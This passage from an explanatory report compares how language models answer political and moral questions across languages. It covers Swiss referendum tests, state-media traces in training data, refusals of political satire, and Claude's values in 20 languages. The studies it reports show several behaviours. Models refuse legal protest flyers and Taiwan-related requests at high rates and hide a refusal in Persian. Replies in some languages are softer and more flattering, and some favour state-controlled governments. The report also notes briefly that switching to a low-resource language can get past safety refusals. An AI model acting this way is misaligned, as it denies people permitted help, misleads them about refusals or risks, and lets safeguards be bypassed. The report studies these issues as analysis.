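"Reasoning" here means only the text that a model writes before its verdict, which may not reflect all the computation behind the verdict. The Chinese reasoning was about a quarter as long as the English, and shorter reasoning tended to go with more lenient verdicts. Length may therefore explain part of the apparent effect of language.

### Swiss popular votes in four languages

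Switzerland is an unusually good place to test political judgement because its citizens vote on national proposals up to four times a year, and the government explains each one in German, French, Italian and Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 proposals from 2021 to 2026 and told them to answer only yes or no. Each model answered each question once in each language, with the randomness turned off.

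Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the German questions, so Barmettler left it out of the main comparison. It refused 54% of the Romansh ones, and 13% when it received the full text of the booklet. The table gives the results for the other eight models, with yes rates as a percentage of the questions each model answered.

| Model | Same answer in all languages (%) | Yes, German | Yes, French | Yes, Italian | Yes, Romansh |
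|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9 | 48 | 48 | 46 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8 | 50 | 46 | 50 | 48 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83.3 | 45 | 52 | 51 | 46 |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.3 | 6 | 17 | 10 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.2 | 54 | 60 | 56 | 58 |
| Command A | 77.1 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 54 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3 | 65 | 54 | 94 | 58 |
| Mistral Large | 50.0 | 17 | 19 | 38 | 82 |

GPT-5.4's answers differed between languages on one vote and Claude's on three. DeepSeek's yes rates were also similar in all four languages, but its answers differed on nearly a fifth of the votes.

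A model that nearly always gives the same answer will look consistent whatever the proposals are. If Grok's answers were random, with yes as frequent as in the table regardless of the proposal, the chance of four noes would be 0.94 × 0.83 × 0.90 × 0.87, or about 61%. The same calculation for GPT-5.4, counting four yeses as well as four noes, gives about 13%. GPT-5.4's 97.9% is therefore much stronger evidence of a stable judgement than Grok's 83.3%.

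Only Llama's and Mistral's answers differed between languages by more than chance would explain. In Italian, Llama answered yes to 94% of the proposals, so a large shift can occur even in a language with plenty of training text. Changes in wording probably don't explain these results, because between 81% and 96% of each model's answers stayed the same when Barmettler gave the models longer versions of the official text.

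Mistral's Romansh result needs more care, because the model refused about 20 of the 48 questions. It said yes to about 23 of the other 28. Its yes rate depends on what one does with the refusals:

| Treatment of the 20 refusals | Yes rate in Romansh |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 23 out of 28 (82%) |
| Count them as no | 23 out of 48 (48%) |
| Count them as yes | 43 out of 48 (90%) |

Even the lowest of these rates is nearly three times the German rate of 17%, so refusals can't explain the whole shift. Some replies counted as refusals may not have been refusals, since Barmettler put ambiguous and multi-paragraph replies in the same category.

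Leaving out the refusals also makes Mistral look more consistent than it was. If it refused to answer in Romansh, the vote still counted as consistent if its other answers agreed. Mistral said yes to only eight proposals in German, so at least 15 of its 23 yeses in Romansh must have been to proposals it rejected in German. It could have given the same answer in all four languages on at most 13 of the 48 votes, or 27%, not the reported 50%.

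German-speaking and French-speaking regions of Switzerland tend to vote differently on issues such as the European Union, welfare and the army. If the models were adapting to their users, their German and French answers should differ most on the proposals that divided those regions. Barmettler found no such pattern. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.23) and small enough to be due to chance, though 48 votes are too few to rule out a weak link.

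High consistency could partly reflect memorisation, since a model that had memorised the vote results could give the same answer in every language without any stable political judgement. GPT-5.4's answers matched the real result on 97.9% of the votes, and its training text probably included news about many of them. Barmettler found no significant drop in how often models matched the result on votes held after their release, but Command A and Llama had only eight such votes each, and the check provides little evidence about GPT-5.4.

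### Opinions that move together

We can tell whether a model's answers change between languages only if they are fairly stable within one. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, therefore first screened out unstable models. They gave 15 models 239 political statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, reworded the prompts and sampled 30 answers to each version. Only six models passed at least half of the stability tests.

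The overall left–right position of those six did not differ significantly between English and the other languages. Answers did differ on a few issues. For example, those in German, Spanish and Italian supported environmental protection somewhat more than those in English. The models did not reproduce the clear differences that opinion surveys find between European countries.

The models might give similar answers because they draw on the same opinions in every language, or because they learned similar opinions separately in each. To find out which, the researchers trained two small models on statements from English-language party manifestos, making one version of each model more left-wing and another more right-wing. They call this "alignment", though it is different from safety training.

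When the models' political views were changed in English, their answers moved by similar amounts in all five languages. The languages differed significantly only on welfare, in the right-wing version of Llama. This suggests that the models do not hold separate opinions in each language, because then only the English answers should have changed. A developer who changes a model's politics in English is therefore likely to change them in German as well, and may find it hard to give the model different views for different countries.

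These were mostly small, older models, and all five languages have plenty of training text. Weeber and colleagues think answers in languages with less text are also unlikely to differ from those in English. Mistral's answers in Romansh were very different from its answers in German, which gives some reason to doubt this.

In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave eight Gemma and Qwen models the Political Compass Test in 14 languages, including Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian. The test uses responses to 62 statements to place people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to +10. The researchers sampled 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format and other settings, and read the probability of each answer directly from the model.

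This let them divide the variation in a model's position into two parts:

Var(*C*) = E[Var(*C* | *s*)] + Var(E[*C* | *s*])

Here *C* is the position on one scale and *s* is a combination of settings. The first part is the average uncertainty within a combination, which arises because the model gives probability to several answers. The second is how much the expected position varies between combinations. Language contributes to the second part, along with the instructions and the answer format.

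Changing the language often shifted a model's position by about 0.5 to 0.8 points. For comparison, a model that ignored the statements and always chose the first option, "strongly disagree", would score 4.4 points towards the authoritarian end of the social scale. The researchers cancelled out this effect by varying the order of the options, but in a test that used only one order, a habit of picking the first option could look like a political view.

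The shifts did not depend in any simple way on how much training text a language had. Switching to Slovenian could shift a model's answers about as much as switching to French. When told to answer as, for example, a left-wing libertarian, a model generally stayed closer to that position than to the opposite one in every language. Debevc and colleagues therefore treat language mainly as a factor that disturbs the measurement, like the answer format, and not as evidence of culturally adapted reasoning.

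That makes sense for a researcher who wants one overall position for a model. But someone who writes in Bulgarian gets the answer the model gives in Bulgarian, however the researcher classifies the difference. Many answers can also change while the average position barely moves, because the changes cancel out, as they did when GLM was given the same stories in another language.

### What forced choices leave out

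Most of these tests made the models choose from fixed options. Ordinary users rarely ask for a one-word answer, and a normal reply might set out arguments on both sides. A model could answer yes in one language and no in another when forced to choose, but give users nearly the same balanced reply in both.

There is good evidence that the format of a test affects the positions it measures. In an English-only experiment, Debevc and colleagues let models write a free answer before matching it to one of the four options, and this changed their measured position. Results can also differ between two fixed-choice tests. On a Swiss election questionnaire in German, the models Barmettler tested generally agreed most with left-wing parties, but on the actual votes most of them were closest to centre and centre-right parties. Some of the drop in agreement with the left may come from the change from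 four options to two, and the study could not fully separate this from a real change in behaviour.

Forced choices do reflect some real differences, though. When Weeber and colleagues asked their retrained models to write opinionated summaries on four issues, the left-trained versions generally wrote the most left-wing summaries and the right-trained versions the least, as in the questionnaire. Yet almost all the summaries leaned left, including those from right-trained models, so the questionnaire ranked the versions better than it predicted what they would write. The researchers did not compare languages in this part of the study.

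The dilemmas that Li and colleagues used are closer to everyday use, because people post such stories to find out whether they were wrong, and the models had to explain their verdicts. Forced choices also occur in practice when a website uses a model to decide whether a post breaks its rules. A verdict that changes with the language then directly affects what happens to the post, even if the model would give a balanced answer in conversation.

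Researchers could measure the answers ordinary users get by sending the same questions as normal messages in each language, several times and in several wordings. Native speakers could then record which side each reply favoured and which arguments it left out. Real conversations would be more natural, but people who write in different languages also ask different questions, which would make the effect of language harder to isolate.

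## Answers about governments and the influence of state-controlled media

A model's answers may differ between languages even if its developer treats every language alike. If a government controls most of the news in a language, the training text in that language will probably contain more praise of the government and less criticism. A model trained on it may then describe the government more favourably in that language than in English.

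*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) tests this explanation in six studies. The first five concern China, and the sixth compares 37 other countries.

| Study | What the researchers did | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looked for Chinese state text in an open training dataset | Descriptive |
| 2 | Checked whether commercial models could complete phrases from state media | Indirect evidence of what the models had read |
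| 3 | Trained a small open model on extra state text | Experiment on the training text |
| 4 | Put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and English | Experiment on the language of the question |
| 5 | Repeated study 4 with real people's questions | Experiment on the language of the question |
| 6 | Compared answers about 37 countries with press freedom there | Correlation |

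No study changed the training text of a commercial model, because only its developer could do that. The case that state media influence ChatGPT or Claude therefore depends on how consistent the six results are with one another.

### State text in the training data

Waight and colleagues began with two collections of "state-coordinated" news, meaning news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. One held about 530,000 newspaper articles that appeared to follow a central government script. The other held nearly 200,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

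They searched for the same wording in CulturaX, an open training dataset built from Common Crawl, by comparing sequences of five words. If no sequence repeats within a document, the similarity of two documents is:

shared sequences / √(sequences in first document × sequences in second document)

Two documents of 100 sequences each that had 20 in common would score 0.2, the threshold for a match. Two research assistants examined pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that in 86% of the pairs, the documents had copied from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% had.

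About 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64% of the total, matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3.3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the copied text.

Most of the matching pages shared only some passages with the state articles, so a match doesn't mean that a whole page is propaganda. The researchers report that matching documents were 41 times as common as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison includes copies of state text anywhere on the web but only Wikipedia's own pages. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to 12.

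Commercial developers might have filtered this material out. To check, the researchers gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of 1,000 distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them from memory, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web text. The test was fairly lenient, since a completion counted as correct if less than 40% of the characters needed changing.

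The models had therefore probably been trained on state-coordinated text, or at least on articles that quoted it. But a model can memorise a slogan without repeating its message when asked about the government, so the researchers also had to test whether training on such text changes a model's answers.

### Changing the training text

For this they used Llama 2 13B, an open Meta model trained on very little Chinese text. They gave separate copies extra pretraining on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about similar topics, or on general Chinese web text. They then gave each copy the same training in answering questions, using English examples. A machine judge compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a version that had no extra pretraining.

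After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's new answer in Chinese was more favourable to the government than its old one nearly 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Training on the other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, so the scripting does not account for the whole rise. Its effect is the difference between the results for the scripted articles and those for the other texts.

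The models' answers when asked whether China is an autocracy illustrate that difference. The original model and the copy trained on 64,000 general web documents both answered yes. The copy trained on the same number of unscripted state news articles answered no and described China's system as a hybrid. The copy trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

The effect was strongest in Chinese. It also appeared in other languages, especially Japanese, which shares many written characters with Chinese, and to some extent in English. State text in one language can therefore influence answers in another, so comparing answers between languages may miss part of its effect.

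One of the paper's reviewers objected that commercial models learn from far more varied text, of which government text is a small part. The researchers replied that government text is a large part of the Chinese text about leaders and institutions. They also pointed out that their model's question-answering training came after the state articles. Even so, the articles came in one concentrated block near the end of training, and models tend to retain recent text better. The experiment shows that state media can change a model's answers, but not how much they have changed any commercial model's answers.

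### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models have learned from Chinese state media, they should answer questions about China's government more favourably in Chinese. Researchers translated pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing the original languages. For questions about China, the assistants chose the Chinese answer as the more favourable one 75.3% of the time. For other questions the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

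When a machine judge replaced the assistants, it rated the Chinese answer more favourable in 72.6% of cases for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for the larger GPT-4o, and in 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. More capable models were therefore not more consistent. But these percentages don't measure how much more favourable the Chinese answers were. The score would be 100% even if every Chinese answer were only very slightly more favourable.

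The result also held for questions that real people had asked about Xi or the Communist Party, including 822 from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. In a sample of the collection's requests about Chinese politics, nearly half were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, and about 30% were for information or an opinion. Any bias in that writing could reach readers who have never used a chatbot.

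These comparisons show that changing the language changes the answer, but they do not show why. People who write in Chinese may be more favourable to China without any pressure from the government, or developers may have trained their models to be more cautious in Chinese. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese than in English, which fits the state-media explanation better than national pride.

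### Press freedom in 37 countries

The final study covered countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, such as Vietnam, Turkmenistan, Japan and Norway. For each country, the researchers asked four models roughly 134 questions about its politics, in English and in the national language. They compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index, which the campaign group Reporters Without Borders compiles.

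Answers in a country's own language tended to favour its government more when its press was less free. In countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similarly favourable, or those in the national language were slightly less so.

This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. For example, there is little text online in Turkmen and Tajik, and a model that handles a language poorly might give blander and therefore kinder answers in it. When the researchers tested for this by asking about the United States and China in the same languages, the pattern largely disappeared, so a general tendency to be kinder in some languages is unlikely to explain it. Sincere patriotism in local writing is harder to rule out because, like state media, it would affect only the answers about that country.

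The index also scores countries rather than languages. For instance, the study uses Afrikaans to represent South Africa, although many of the country's journalists write in English.

### Do newer models show the same pattern?

The original tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Developers had retired essentially all of these models by the time the paper appeared, according to the researchers' Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. The researchers therefore repeated the tests on newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3.

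The pattern remained in newer models. *Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, reports that all nine were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Messing, a co-author of the *Nature* paper, gives a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers in the national language. Press freedom therefore statistically accounts for about 79% of the variation between countries, but does not necessarily cause it. *Cross-National Audit* explains that the correlation covers 38 countries because the team added China as a reference point.

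Unlike the old tests, the new ones leave out any question that a model refused in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions in the country comparison and GPT-5.5 only 2.5%, so the scores of different models are based on different sets of questions.

Newer models also completed far more of the state-media phrases from memory. Some of the increase may come from a difference in prompting, since *Memorization Evidence* notes that the team told only the newer models to continue the text without comment. Comparing the two kinds of phrase within each model is more reliable, because the same instruction applied to both. In that comparison, newer models still completed state-media phrases at least as often as ordinary ones.

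A small gap between languages can be misleading. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answer was more favourable to China than its English answer in only 59% of comparisons, because its English answers were already strongly favourable. *Cross-Model Audit* detects such cases by comparing different models in the same language. By this measure, DeepSeek's odds of giving the more favourable answer about China were about 40 times those of the average model, so its answer would be the more favourable in about 98% of comparisons with an average model.

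A developer could close the gap between languages by secretly translating every question into English. Waight and colleagues point out that this would hide the influence of state media on the model without removing it.

Cleaning up the training text might not be enough either, because many chatbots now search the web before they answer. FDD's *AI Amplified Narratives* (2026), from an American advocacy think tank, argues that chatbots often cite state media because it is free to read, while many Western newspapers charge readers and block AI companies' software. Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer*, an audit of answers about Iran in Persian, found that different models gave nearly the same kind of answer when given identical search results. This suggests that search can matter more than the choice of model, although a machine judge scored the answers and no human checked its scores.

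### When the subject matters and the language stays the same

Models can also treat governments differently within a single language. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested this in English. The Board reviews Meta's content decisions, and Meta funds it through an independent trust. In March 2026 the Board asked ten models, including one of Meta's, to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. It sent the requests from Australia, where such criticism is legal.

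Five of the places actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US, have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive group and 14% of those about the permissive one. These are the refusal rates for eight of the models, under the Board's shortened names ("Claude Sonnet 4" was in fact version 4.5):

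| Model | Permissive places (%) | Restrictive places (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0 | 0 |

Three of the eight models treated the two groups almost equally, so developers can avoid the difference. Elsewhere, the report gives Gemini 3 Flash a 25% refusal rate for Taiwan, which contradicts the zero above. The figures would agree if the labels of the Google and DeepSeek models were swapped in that part of the report.

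Taiwan is the main exception to the pattern. It has strong protections for free speech, yet Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of requests about it, compared with 47.5% for the other permissive places. Local law can't explain this difference, but the models may have learned to refuse more requests on any politically sensitive subject, including relations between Taiwan and China.

When the models gave a yes-or-no opinion, they were more likely to answer that people should support the permissive governments than the restrictive ones. They were also more likely to answer that there was no good reason to protest against the restrictive governments, but 57% of those answers mentioned risk, compared with 12% of the equivalent answers about permissive places. Many of the models' answers against protesting therefore seem to be warnings about danger rather than approval of the restrictive governments.

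The Board could not tell whether the refusals came from the training text, safety training or a deliberate rule. Some models cited laws against insulting a monarch, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable. Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that neither this study nor the *Nature* paper shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated the American models.

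Waight and colleagues varied only the language, and the Board varied only the subject, so neither result is enough to predict how a model would respond to a request in Thai for a flyer about Thailand's king. To find out, researchers would have to vary both, for example by requesting flyers about the kings of Thailand and the UK in both Thai and English.

### Countries with a language of their own

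Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence a model most when it publishes a lot of text, repeats the same phrases, and uses a language with little other text and few speakers abroad. Suppose a government and the newspapers it controls publish a million web pages. Those pages would be half of the text in a language with two million pages, but only 0.5% in a language with 200 million.

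People in a country like Turkmenistan, where the state controls the press and few outsiders write in the national language, are therefore especially likely to get the government's view from a chatbot. They may not recognise it, because a chatbot can repeat the view without naming the newspaper it came from. The researchers have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models in this way, but they expect some to try.

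The same mechanism can also spread useful information. In a smaller study of childhood vaccination in 59 countries with 41 different schedules, the researchers found signs that health authorities' published advice also influences models. A health ministry might therefore improve the answers its citizens get by publishing clear advice in the national language. However, one reviewer pointed out that a model answering in a smaller language can draw on information from larger ones, so it might give parents another country's schedule.

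Countries that share a language have less control over what models learn in that language. Someone in Kazakhstan who asks about politics in Russian may get an answer that reflects Russia's media more than Kazakhstan's. The 37-country study included Kazakh but not Russian, so it can't show how often this happens.

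## When a difference is a fault and when it is adaptation

A difference in a model's behaviour between languages is cultural adaptation if the norms, laws or wishes of a language's users can justify it, and an inconsistency if they can't. For example, a model might address a stranger more formally in Korean than in Dutch because Korean speakers expect it. Few people would defend a chatbot that praises a government more in one language because the government controls the newspapers where that language is spoken. Researchers can measure whether a model behaves differently in two languages, but those measurements can't establish whether it should.

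### Claude's values in 20 languages

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, measured how much Claude's replies vary in everyday use. The sample was 309,815 conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task. It was split equally across three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, with about 5,000 conversations for each model in each language.

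Earlier work at the company had identified 3,307 values in Claude's replies, and the researchers grouped these into 339. Claude then marked each of the 339 as present or absent in every conversation. The researchers used a statistical technique to arrange the values along four axes, based on which ones tended to appear together. For example, warm replies were often encouraging but less often rigorous, so warmth and rigour lie at opposite ends of one axis.

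| Axis | Typical values at each end | Languages nearest each end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Accommodation; harm reduction | Arabic; English |
| Warmth or rigour | Encouragement; accuracy | Hindi and Arabic; English and Russian |
| Depth or brevity | Nuance; compliance | English; Arabic |
| Candour or execution | Honesty; getting results | Dutch; Indonesian |

People ask for different things in different languages, so the researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. Claude's behaviour still differed between languages, most of all on the second and fourth axes in the table. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude joked more and praised users' ideas more often. In English and Russian, it challenged assumptions and asked for evidence more often. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one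 in Russian, and who might come away with different impressions of how good the plan is.

These tendencies are small. The four axes capture only 15% of the variation between conversations that remains after the controls. Anthropic also describes the differences between models as small compared with the variation between conversations. On the caution axis, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 average 0.38 standard deviations apart. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. With about 15,000 conversations per language, even much smaller differences between languages would be statistically clear, so a statistically clear difference in averages is little help in predicting any single reply.

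The labels may also be biased. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* points out that Sonnet 4.6, one of the models under study, assigned them. The model might mistake ordinary Hindi courtesies for warmth. Anthropic tested the labelling on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule out remaining bias.

Anthropic did not choose these differences, and its researchers write that they do not yet know how much of the variation is desirable. The variation may come from uneven amounts of training text, the kind of text available in each language, or real differences in conversational norms. Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the values it should express, does not specify how those values should vary between languages.

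The differences may matter beyond tone. On Anthropic's axes, the end opposite warmth includes accuracy, and the end opposite deference includes harm reduction. If a friendlier reply leaves out a necessary warning, the user is worse off. The study can't show how often this happens, because its labels record which values a reply expresses, not whether its content is correct.

### The case for the same behaviour everywhere

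The argument for uniform behaviour has three premises:

1. A safety rule should protect people equally, whatever language they speak.
2. People can rely on a model only if they can predict how it will behave.
3. A rule gives little protection if anyone can escape it by changing language.

Equal protection is the most basic of these. Mixing bleach with the wrong cleaning product produces the same gas in Nairobi as in London, so there is no good reason to warn only the English speaker. But equal protection sometimes requires different answers. Someone in Nairobi who is thinking of suicide needs the number of a Kenyan helpline, not an American one. *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Claude in six languages, found that Claude's cultural knowledge was more reliable in crisis referrals and creative writing than in ceremonies and rituals.

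Predictability matters because most users can't check how a model replies in other languages. A Hindi speaker with a business plan never sees the reply that a Russian speaker would get. A company that tests a customer-service chatbot in English also needs to know whether the results will hold in the other languages it sells in. But differences can be predictable if people are told about them, just as drivers cope with different speed limits in other countries because there are signs. The need for predictability is therefore an argument against hidden differences, such as those that Anthropic discovered only after releasing its models, and a weaker argument against published ones.

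The premise about escape is the hardest to rebut when a request could endanger other people. Translation software is free, so someone whose request fails in English can try it in Zulu and translate the answer back. The victim need not speak Zulu or live near people who do. For this kind of request, a model is therefore only as safe as it is in its least safe language. But the premise does not apply where there is no rule to escape, as when someone asks in two languages whether to move in with ageing parents and follows the advice they prefer.

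Making a model behave the same way in every language also requires choosing one behaviour, and the default may not be neutral. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models a survey of cultural values and found that most leaned towards the United States when the instructions named no culture. Making one of these models consistent could mean giving speakers of every language the American answer. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude’s Constitution Have a Culture?*, raises a similar concern about written principles, since the people who write them belong to particular cultures.

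This is a good reason to involve more people in writing the shared rules, but a weaker reason to abandon shared rules altogether, because some of them, such as a rule against helping someone poison a neighbour, are not specifically American.

### The case for variation

The opposing argument needs four premises:

1. Manners differ, so the same words can be polite in one language and rude in another.
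2. Laws differ, so the same act can be legal for one user and a crime for another.
3. People reasonably disagree about morality, and a developer has no right to settle the matter for the whole world.
4. The language of a request shows which manners, laws and moral views apply.

A word-for-word translation of a polite English refusal may sound cold or arrogant in another language, so a developer who insisted on identical wording would be treating some users worse. This justifies only differences in phrasing, though, and changing the tone of an answer can easily change its content too.

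Laws also differ, but they depend on where a person is. If a model withheld something in German because German law required it, a user in Berlin could get it by switching to English, while a German speaker in Argentina would lose it for no reason. A developer who wants to follow local law therefore needs to know the user's location.

The case for letting a model's values vary by language is most appealing on questions where people disagree morally. If a company gave a billion people the same view of what adults owe their parents, it could gradually make the world's opinions more alike, which would be a remarkable power for a few employees in California. But giving the majority view in each language would have a similar effect within each community. A woman who asks a chatbot whether she may refuse an arranged marriage may be asking because she disagrees with her family and neighbours, and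 the majority view would only repeat what she can already hear from them.

Models also estimate the views of local majorities poorly. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models' estimates of how acceptable people find various behaviours with survey answers. Across 54 societies, the correlation for GPT-5 was only 0.28, so its estimates accounted for about 8% of the variation between societies. If a developer asked a model to follow local norms, it would often follow an inaccurate estimate of them.

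### One language, many countries

The premise that language reveals culture is the weakest of the four. French is an official language in 27 countries, and only about 80 million of its more than 300 million speakers are native. Swahili is an official language of Kenya and Tanzania, and many of its speakers grew up with another language. From language alone, a model can infer little about the values of a Senegalese lawyer who writes in French or a Congolese trader who writes in Swahili.

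Arabic has more than 420 million native speakers, and *LLM Alignment for the Arabs* (Keleg, 2025) argues that developers wrongly treat them as a single culture. In one Arabic test, the only correct answer to a question about what men should wear to a family gathering is a robe and headdress typical of some Gulf countries. Another test marks as false the statement that men and women can sit together in cafes "in the Arabic culture", although they do in many Arab countries. A model that scored perfectly on these tests would be wrong about a large share of Arabic speakers.

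*The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 864 survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Even when the prompts named the country, models gave the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of questions when asked in Arabic, compared with 46.5% when asked in English. Using Arabic therefore hid differences between countries that the models could partly represent in English.

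The answers also became less accurate. Switching from English to Arabic, Persian or Turkish lowered the models' average agreement with survey results by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and nearly all 26 models did worse. Zahraei and colleagues could not tell whether the models understood the cultures less well in those languages or were worse at the languages themselves. Either way, someone who writes in Arabic hoping for a more Arab answer may get a less accurate one.

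Many people also use several languages. Keleg notes that the same person might choose Standard Arabic, a local dialect, English or French depending on the situation. If a model's values changed with the language, a Moroccan accountant could get one moral outlook at work in French and another at home in Arabic.

This suggests testing a model by keeping the user the same and changing only the language. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) gives the example of a British user who asks an ambiguous question about literature and gets Shakespeare in English but Cervantes in Spanish. Both sides of the argument should call this a fault, because the user's culture has not changed.

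The researchers asked three open models everyday questions in eight languages and measured agreement as:

κ = (*P*o − *P*e) / (1 − *P*e)

Here *P*o is how often a model gave the same answer in two languages, and *P*e is how often the answers would match by chance. A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The models scored between 0.31 and 0.58. Telling them to answer as a person from a named country raised the average by less than 0.04, so even specifying a nationality did little to make their answers more consistent across languages.

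Resck and colleagues then trained each model to prefer whichever answer it had given in the most languages. This raised the scores by 0.07 to 0.10, but in Llama it reduced accuracy on questions about particular cultures by 5.5 to 7.8 percentage points. A variant of the method recovered most of that loss. Agreement alone is a poor goal, because a model that gave a Mexican user the American answer in all eight languages would score perfectly.

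What users say about themselves is a better source of information about their culture than the language they write in. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), naming a country strongly shifted the values all three models expressed, and generally mattered more than the language did. But the study also warns of "sycophancy to stated identity", in which a model tells people what it assumes someone from their country wants to hear. For example, a user may mention living in Japan only because they want to know which tax form to fill in.

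Local knowledge can also matter whatever language the user writes in. The cultural half of *XL-SafetyBench* hides a local taboo inside an ordinary request, such as a plan to thank someone in France with chrysanthemums, which are associated with death there. The mistake would embarrass an English-speaking visitor as much as a French host.

### Hard cases

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models tested by government bodies tended to avoid a flat "no" in Persian, French, Japanese and Korean, where it can seem impolite. This is good adaptation as long as users can tell that the model has refused and why. When asked in Persian about creating malware, one model gave general information about software development and never mentioned malware, while its English reply explained why the request was unethical. Neither reply was dangerous, but the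 Persian one was at fault because the user might not have realised that it was a refusal.

Two other Persian replies differed from the English ones in substance as well as tone. When a user suggested denying girls an education, the English reply strongly condemned the idea, but the Persian one said only that girls could benefit from education, so the softer wording also weakened the judgement. When a user asked what to do about a neighbour who was making unlicensed firearms, the English reply advised avoiding contact and reporting it, while the Persian reply advised talking to the neighbour. That advice could get someone shot, and courtesy can't justify the risk. Only one person assessed the Persian replies, so these cases show that such faults can occur but not how often.

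Canada's testers assessed replies in Cantonese on behalf of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One request, to copy T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, was meant to test whether a model would help with something illegal, but the testers noticed that copying the poem was legal in Canada. Eliot died in 1965, and Canadian copyright in the poem expired 50 years later, at the start of 2016. In Britain, copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death, so the poem is protected until the end of 2035. A Cantonese speaker in Toronto should therefore get the same answer as an English speaker there, but a different answer from a Cantonese speaker in Manchester. If the model doesn't know where the user is, it can explain that the answer depends on the country.

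**Softer criticism of a risky plan.** Suppose a model reviews a plan for a restaurant that will probably run out of money within a year. Its Russian reply opens with the cash problem, while its Hindi reply praises the menu first. This may be harmless if Hindi speakers expect some praise and don't take it as a prediction of success. A direct translation of the Russian reply might even mislead them if they took blunt criticism to mean that the plan was hopeless. Whether the difference is a fault depends on what readers conclude, so researchers could show each reply to native speakers and ask how likely the restaurant is to fail. If Russian readers said 70% and Hindi readers said 30%, the Hindi reply would be at fault, even if it suited local manners.

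**A moral verdict that most speakers reject.** Suppose that 70% of English speakers and 70% of Hindi speakers would excuse someone for missing a cousin's wedding, but a model excuses it in English and condemns it in Hindi. The harsher verdict can't be an adaptation to Hindi speakers' values, because most of them disagree with it. This is a realistic worry, since the earlier tests of moral judgement found little sign that models' verdicts followed the values of each language's speakers.

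Even where populations disagree, a model need not take a side. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, includes a question about jirgas, the councils of elders that settle disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The approved answer explains why many communities value jirgas and mentions criticism that some rulings conflict with human rights standards. The rejected answer is that modern courts should probably replace them. A model could give the approved answer in both Pashto and English without insulting anyone or hiding anything.

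### What would justify a difference

These cases suggest that a difference is justified if the developer intends and discloses it, speakers of the language endorse it, and it meets a minimum standard that applies in every language.

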